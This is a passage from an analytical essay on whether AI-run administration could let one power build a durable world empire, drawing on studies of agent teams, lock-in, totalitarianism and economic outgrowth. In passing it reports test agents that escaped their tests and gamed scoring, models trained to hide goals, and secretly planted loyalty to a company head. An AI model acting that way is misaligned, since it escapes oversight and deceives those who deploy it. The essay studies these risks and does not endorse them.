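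These were ordinary agency problems. The developer wanted an honest test of ability within set bounds, the agents pursued something related but different, and the developer could not see everything they were doing as they did it. The agents did not need to be selfish or quarrel for this to happen. Shulman's copies would trust one another because they shared aims, but that helps a ruler only if those aims are his. If their aims differ even slightly from his, good cooperation among the agents makes the problem worse. Rome's governors were easier to control partly because they were rivals, and one general would often fight another on the emperor's behalf.

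The incidents are limited evidence of how AI agents would behave in government. They took place in tests, most of which measured skill at breaking into systems, and agents that had spent years running a tax office might behave differently. METR's finding about the scoring doesn't suggest that the agents wanted to rule anyone. But officials who stole from peasants cost the Qing dynasty much of its revenue without wanting to overthrow it.

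### Does adding agents help?

The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. New people need training, and the number of pairs who may have to talk rises much faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

Suppose each member of a team spends 1 per cent of his time communicating with each colleague. A team of n members then does the useful work of n[1 − 0.01(n − 1)] people. The total peaks at about 25 when the team has 50 members, and a team of 100 does the work of one person. If AI agents communicated faster and needed only a tenth as much time for each colleague, the best size would rise to about 500, but adding members beyond that would still reduce the total.

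A hierarchy avoids most of these exchanges. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a centre needs only one link to each branch. But details are lost as messages pass up and down. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, calls this loss part of a "coordination tax". Each agent has to compress its information into a message, so the others work from an incomplete version.

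Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with four ways of organising several, in 180 combinations of models, tasks and structures, using similar tools and amounts of computing. The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

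Central control also reduced mistakes. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents that worked independently amplified errors about 17 times, while teams with a coordinator amplified them about four times. But teams tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of a task. Better models may therefore reduce the need for teams. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite other research in which several agents failed to outperform one strong agent.

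Later work has not overturned this picture. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), on teams of AI agents that build software, reports that earlier studies found gains levelling off or reversing as teams grew. They attributed this to repeated work, too little variety among the agents, and the burden of coordination. Copies of one AI are especially prone to the first two problems, because agents that think alike are likely to find the same answers and miss the same errors.

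Much of an empire's work resembles the financial task more than the planning one. A thousand districts can assess taxes, repair roads and hear lawsuits at the same time, with occasional instructions from the centre. A war plan or currency reform is harder to divide. This is close to Arbital's distinction between designing an airliner and playing Go. AI might therefore extend routine administration much further than it extends strategy, although a single AI strategist might still be better than any human one.

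The experiments used small teams and models that are now old. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents worked together without anyone organising them, so large groups can coordinate well enough for some purposes. But METR's counts of agents and messages do not show how much of that activity was useful, or whether a few agents could have done the same.

### Which limits would remain?

The four limits would probably change as follows if AI systems became as capable as skilled officials.

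| Internal limit | Probable change | What would still restrict the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to process reports | Mostly goes | Slow or inconsistent action on the results |
| Unwritten local knowledge | Shrinks | New events, and facts that people hide or falsify |
| Loyalty of agents | Returns in a new form | Many copies with the same fault, and the people who train them |
| Overhead of coordination | Shrinks for work that divides easily | Tasks in which each step depends on the last |

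Distance would hardly matter for decisions. Light travels halfway around the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, and a local AI official could handle anything more urgent. Troops and supplies would still take time to move.

Loyalty is the most doubtful of the four because the people who build the AI would take over some of the governors' old power. Davidson and colleagues warn that the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, which could end up running an army or a government. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a chosen moment. If a ruler relied on a single supplier, any one of a few engineers might be able to corrupt every official at once, whereas each of an emperor's generals had only his own army.

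To reduce this danger, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. This resembles the old practice of giving one official control of the troops and another control of the money. Using several suppliers makes a takeover harder, but the ruler then has to coordinate agents with different makers and possibly different loyalties.

Even with perfectly loyal agents, an empire would still have to decide what to do. Farrell and Shalizi point out that officials constantly choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Second World War, for example, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. An AI system could carry out whatever balance the ruler chose, but provinces with different interests would still disagree with it, so the discontent that limits a country's size in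 Alesina and Spolaore's account would remain. AI could, however, make it easier to give each province its own rules, which might let an empire hold more provinces before discontent outweighed the savings from size.

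## Would an AI-run empire last, and could rivals still stop it?

The 41 empires in Arbesman's study had about a 0.46 per cent chance of ending each year. For a state to have an even chance of lasting a million years, that chance would need to be roughly 6,600 times lower. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could make such a state possible.

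In their definition, lock-in happens when an important feature of the long-term future goes from being notably uncertain to having far fewer outcomes with a real chance. Human extinction would be one example. The relevant kind for an empire is value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely to adopt values outside it.

Finnveden and his co-authors assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They then make three claims:

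1. People could store detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those goals until something outside stopped them.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

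The claims concern what is feasible, not what is likely. The first depends on keeping many copies of the same record. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a computer that follows the majority will be wrong only when at least two copies are, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001 per cent. Empires also had written laws, but after a lawgiver died, nobody could ask him what he had meant. A stored AI mind could answer questions about cases its makers never considered.

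### Four reasons why governments fell

Finnveden and colleagues name four past sources of instability and explain why each might disappear.

Foreign intervention ended Nazi Germany after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns by 1853, when the arrival of an American fleet prompted its government to rearm. AI would not by itself remove the threat from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues assume a world government or something close to it, and claim only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

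Ageing and death bring new leaders with different views. AI systems don't age, and copies in many places would survive an accident or an assassination. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways. But this average doesn't measure how much harm a ruler's death can do to an empire. The Mongol Empire split after Möngke died, and a khan who never aged would at least have postponed the split.

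Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming gathered people into larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of new values would disappear once people had invented every major technology. It might disappear sooner if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it. A nervous government could also ban further research, but a ban is safe only if it applies to everyone, as Japan's experience with guns shows.

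Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. Loyal AI forces would remove that danger. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run empire could handle a revolt by the rest of the population with overwhelming force and, if necessary, surveillance. They estimate that computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. They report that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, the annual bill after ten years would be between about 2 per cent of world output and slightly more than all of it. They think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

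### Would the AI stay loyal?

The second claim is the weakest of the three, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. They are confident that values can be stored and that a dominant institution can be defended, but less sure that developers can give AI systems the intended goals or that the systems will keep them. An AI governor has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning may change them.

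They propose that the institution could reset its AI systems to a tested state, as Shulman suggested for emulations. It could also let a majority of copies decide difficult cases and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. Majority votes correct random drift in individual copies, but not a flaw that the copies share. The institution could also keep its systems away from arguments that tend to change their goals, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

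Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. It would need only human-level AI, and it could run slow, expensive tests because no competitor would be rushing it. But an institution that becomes dominant by winning a race will probably do so with systems it built in a hurry, like the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026, and those systems will then help run the careful tests. A world government founded by agreement might avoid this. So might one that starts out modestly stable and becomes more so over decades, which Finnveden and colleagues consider possible.

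If an empire's AI officials turned disloyal, ordinary politics would not necessarily return. One forecast is that if nobody learns to control advanced AI, AI systems with goals of their own will probably rule the world. The human ruler would have lost his empire to his officials, but one centre might still govern everything.

### Caplan and Hanson on a world without rivals

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or had just been unlucky. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its controls and moved towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan concluded that such a regime lasts only if each leader hands power to a true believer. But if freer and richer countries exist, the regime must expose its future leaders to them or fall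 dangerously behind. Leaders who are exposed to these countries see how much better people live there and lose faith.

A totalitarian world state would face no such dilemma because its citizens would have no outside world to see. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan therefore names as dangers any technology that helps to solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also considers such outcomes not particularly likely. It expects that a regime trying to make itself permanent would face technical obstacles and resistance from its citizens and other countries, though other countries could resist only until the regime controlled the world.

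Robin Hanson's essay *Will World Government Rot?* raises the opposite possibility, that a world government would decay as it aged. The biosphere and industries with many competing firms keep renewing themselves, but individual organisms die and older firms grow more slowly. Large software systems and legal codes also become more tangled with age, so each change is harder than the last. An overhaul, such as the emperor Justinian's reorganisation of Roman law, helps for a while, but programmers eventually discard most large software systems and write new ones. Hanson adds that politicians with no outside competitor are freer to pursue internal quarrels and private gain. He leaves open whether a world government would be more like a competitive industry or a single ageing firm.

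Caplan's theory predicts that a closed state will last and that contact with outsiders will weaken it. Japan fits this fairly well. The Tokugawa family ruled for more than 260 years, tightly limited foreign contact for most of that time, and lost power 15 years after the American fleet arrived. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice while keeping most of its people from learning how people live in the South. But Qin China fell within 15 years of defeating its last rival, and no richer neighbour had demoralised its officials. Caplan could reply that Qin fell because it mishandled its succession, but that would mean isolation is not enough to make a state last.

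Hanson's concern implies stagnation. The best match is Qing China, which decayed for a century with few serious rivals nearby but kept nearly all its land. The survival studies are less helpful because their findings conflict on whether states grow more fragile with age.

The Qing case also suggests that Caplan and Hanson could both be right. Decay makes a state less able to survive a shock, but a shock still has to come. A world state could grow rigid and poor for centuries without collapsing if no outsider could invade and no rebel could win.

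AI would not necessarily prevent this kind of decay, since an AI-run government would itself be a large software system. Resetting an AI official restores its original goals but doesn't update procedures that no longer suit the world. The government could stop the world from changing, which Finnveden and colleagues accept as an extreme option, or it could let provinces try different methods and copy the best. Letting provinces experiment would renew the system but might also create new centres of power. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a world government that doesn't decay. He imagines it pursuing bad goals with great skill by using futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets choose policies.

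### Why did earlier leaders not seize the world?

All this assumes that one power has already won. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether the leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. It could then form a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In past races for technologies such as nuclear weapons and satellites, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI takes only days or weeks to go from human ability to far beyond it, but if that takes decades, several projects will advance together.

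The United States came closest to such an advantage from July 1945 to August 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes a serious discussion at the time about how to use this monopoly. One option was to build up the arsenal and threaten other countries with attack. Another was to trade the monopoly for an international authority over nuclear technology. The United States proposed such an authority in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union refused because the communist countries would have been outvoted.

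The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army was by far the largest in Europe. Even so, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks a first strike was possible for a few years and that the main obstacle was political. Few voters would have accepted killing millions of people who had not attacked them.

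Bostrom argues that people with a decisive advantage might not use it. They may prefer a comfortable position to a gamble for everything, follow moral rules that forbid taking over, expect to lose too much, or be unable to trust one another with the plan. He thinks an AI might lack some of these restraints. The nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a four-year lead need not produce a world empire, but the evidence is weaker if machines make the decision or do the fighting.

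### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The country ahead in AI might not need to fight its rivals if it could outgrow them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether such a country could grow until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output. He sets military intervention aside and calls his conclusions tentative.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one keeps the same share forever. Davidson argues that AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. His equation is

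Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose k is 0.001, a leader starts with an output of 60, and everyone else together starts with 40. At first, the leader's economy grows by 6 per cent a year and the others' combined economy grows by 4 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
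|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite two months later, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. It still shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming late in a long period in which little seemed to change.

Trade makes the first condition hard to meet. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would behave as one larger economy and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70 per cent, if the country gained as much as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce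 more than half.

No country is self-sufficient either. Advanced chips are made in steps spread across many countries, and they require lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. A country that cut itself off would have to rebuild those steps, and Davidson supposes that its output might fall to a third for a time. If all countries suffered equally, the leader would keep its share. It could threaten to cut itself off to bargain for favourable trade, or it could separate gradually.

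Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Copying is easier than discovery, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century. American AI firms would also want to sell to German factories, which would put the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson thinks a group that had seized power might do so, or an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian states. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter replies that leaks would become rare once AI systems did all the research, since no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country with a large enough head start could then outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a strict embargo.

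Davidson also considers a single company with $1 trillion of factories and robots. If these doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If they doubled every year, as he had estimated for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of AI progress comes first, but he still considers it unlikely that one company would outgrow the rest of the world.

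### When does a lead grow?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled whether an early lead in AGI fades or grows. In the simplest case without self-improving AI, the gap between leader and follower widens if

βρ > ab

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the leader's technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use. Without these effects, the gaps in technology and use would close at rates a and b. If both rates are 20 per cent a year, ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.15, βρ is 0.0225, below ab, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.25, βρ is 0.0625, above ab, and the leader pulls away.

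Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values. The follower caught up in only 20 to 24 per cent of them, whether the initial head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mainly widened the eventual gap. The leader reached a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the assumptions. In 96 per cent of those extreme cases, the technology gap was self-reinforcing, as in an intelligence explosion.

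These shares depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap feeds on itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence-explosion term from the start. The model also assumes that people can control AGI and deploy it reliably. Its more useful result is that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and has little influence once self-improving technology drives the gap.

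Current leads in AI seem short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. One developer's lead over another could be shorter, because rival closed models may be closer, or longer, because a developer may keep a better model unreleased. But the estimate suggests that knowledge still spreads quickly.

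A four-month lead could matter more if AI sped up its own development. Sytsma cites an estimate that recent software progress doubles the effective power of a given amount of computing about every six months. At that pace, a four-month lead multiplies effective power by 1.6. If automated research cut the doubling time to between one and two months, the same lead would multiply it by between 4 and 16.

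### Could nuclear weapons and chip suppliers stop a leader?

A country that falls behind in AI could still have nuclear weapons. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* holds that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to be nearly perfect to make conquest safe. If a rival had 200 missiles and the leader could destroy each one with 99 per cent reliability, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13 per cent, assuming the failures are independent. At 99.9 per cent reliability, it would be 82 per cent. Missile defences might stop the few that survived, but the leader could not test the whole system before relying on it.

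Nuclear weapons are less useful against a country that merely outgrows its neighbours. No single year of fast growth justifies a nuclear war, and by the time the danger is obvious, the growing country may have better defences. A worried government might instead sabotage that country's data centres early, or threaten to. It would have to know how far its rival's AI had advanced, and accept the risk of retaliation.

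As long as several countries control essential steps in chip production, any of them could slow a leader without violence by refusing to sell to it. They could equally join the leader and deny chips to everyone else. Sytsma finds that a hardware shortage does not necessarily help the follower. If the leader spends its extra income on more chips, the shortage can become a barrier that the follower never has the money to overcome.

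### What would be left to stop it?

Rivals probably could no longer stop a leader that controlled more than half of the output that growth depends on, kept its technology from spreading, and escaped attack or embargo while its lead was small. To conquer nuclear states rather than outgrow them, the leader would also have to disarm them. No single country controls that much output today, and a gap of four months suggests that nobody is keeping their technology from spreading. But the conditions are linked, because AI that widened the lead could also help the leader keep its secrets and find its rivals' missiles.

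With rivals gone, little outside the state would threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. A state that faced only that risk would have an even chance of lasting almost 700,000 years. In practice, its survival would depend on internal factors: whether its AI systems kept their goals, its institutions could still adapt, and its parts stayed together.

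Victory could make the last of these harder. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the winners can do the same to the other 25. He thinks that a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, and that within a single country the government could stop any group from breaking away. That government would need enforcers who obeyed it. An alliance would be more vulnerable to such a split, because its members would still have their own governments, armies and data centres, but would no longer have a common enemy.
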